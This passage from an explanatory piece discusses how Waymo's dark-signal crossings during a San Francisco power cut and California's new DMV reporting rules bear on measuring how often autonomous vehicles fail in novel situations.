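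The San Francisco power cut is a partial exception, because Waymo reported that its cars had made 7,000 crossings at dark signals. A miss rate would also require the number of crossings that went wrong. The crossings were all in one city on one day, so they provide little evidence about floods or traffic breaks.

New rules in California will fill some of the gaps. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles traveled among the data that companies must report. Regulators will be able to calculate failures per mile from these figures, but calculating failures per novel situation would require reviewing a random sample of drives and noting every strange event, including those the car handled well. If such an event occurred once in 10,000 miles, reviewers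 would need to check about a million miles of driving to find 100, and the sample would probably still miss the rarest kinds.
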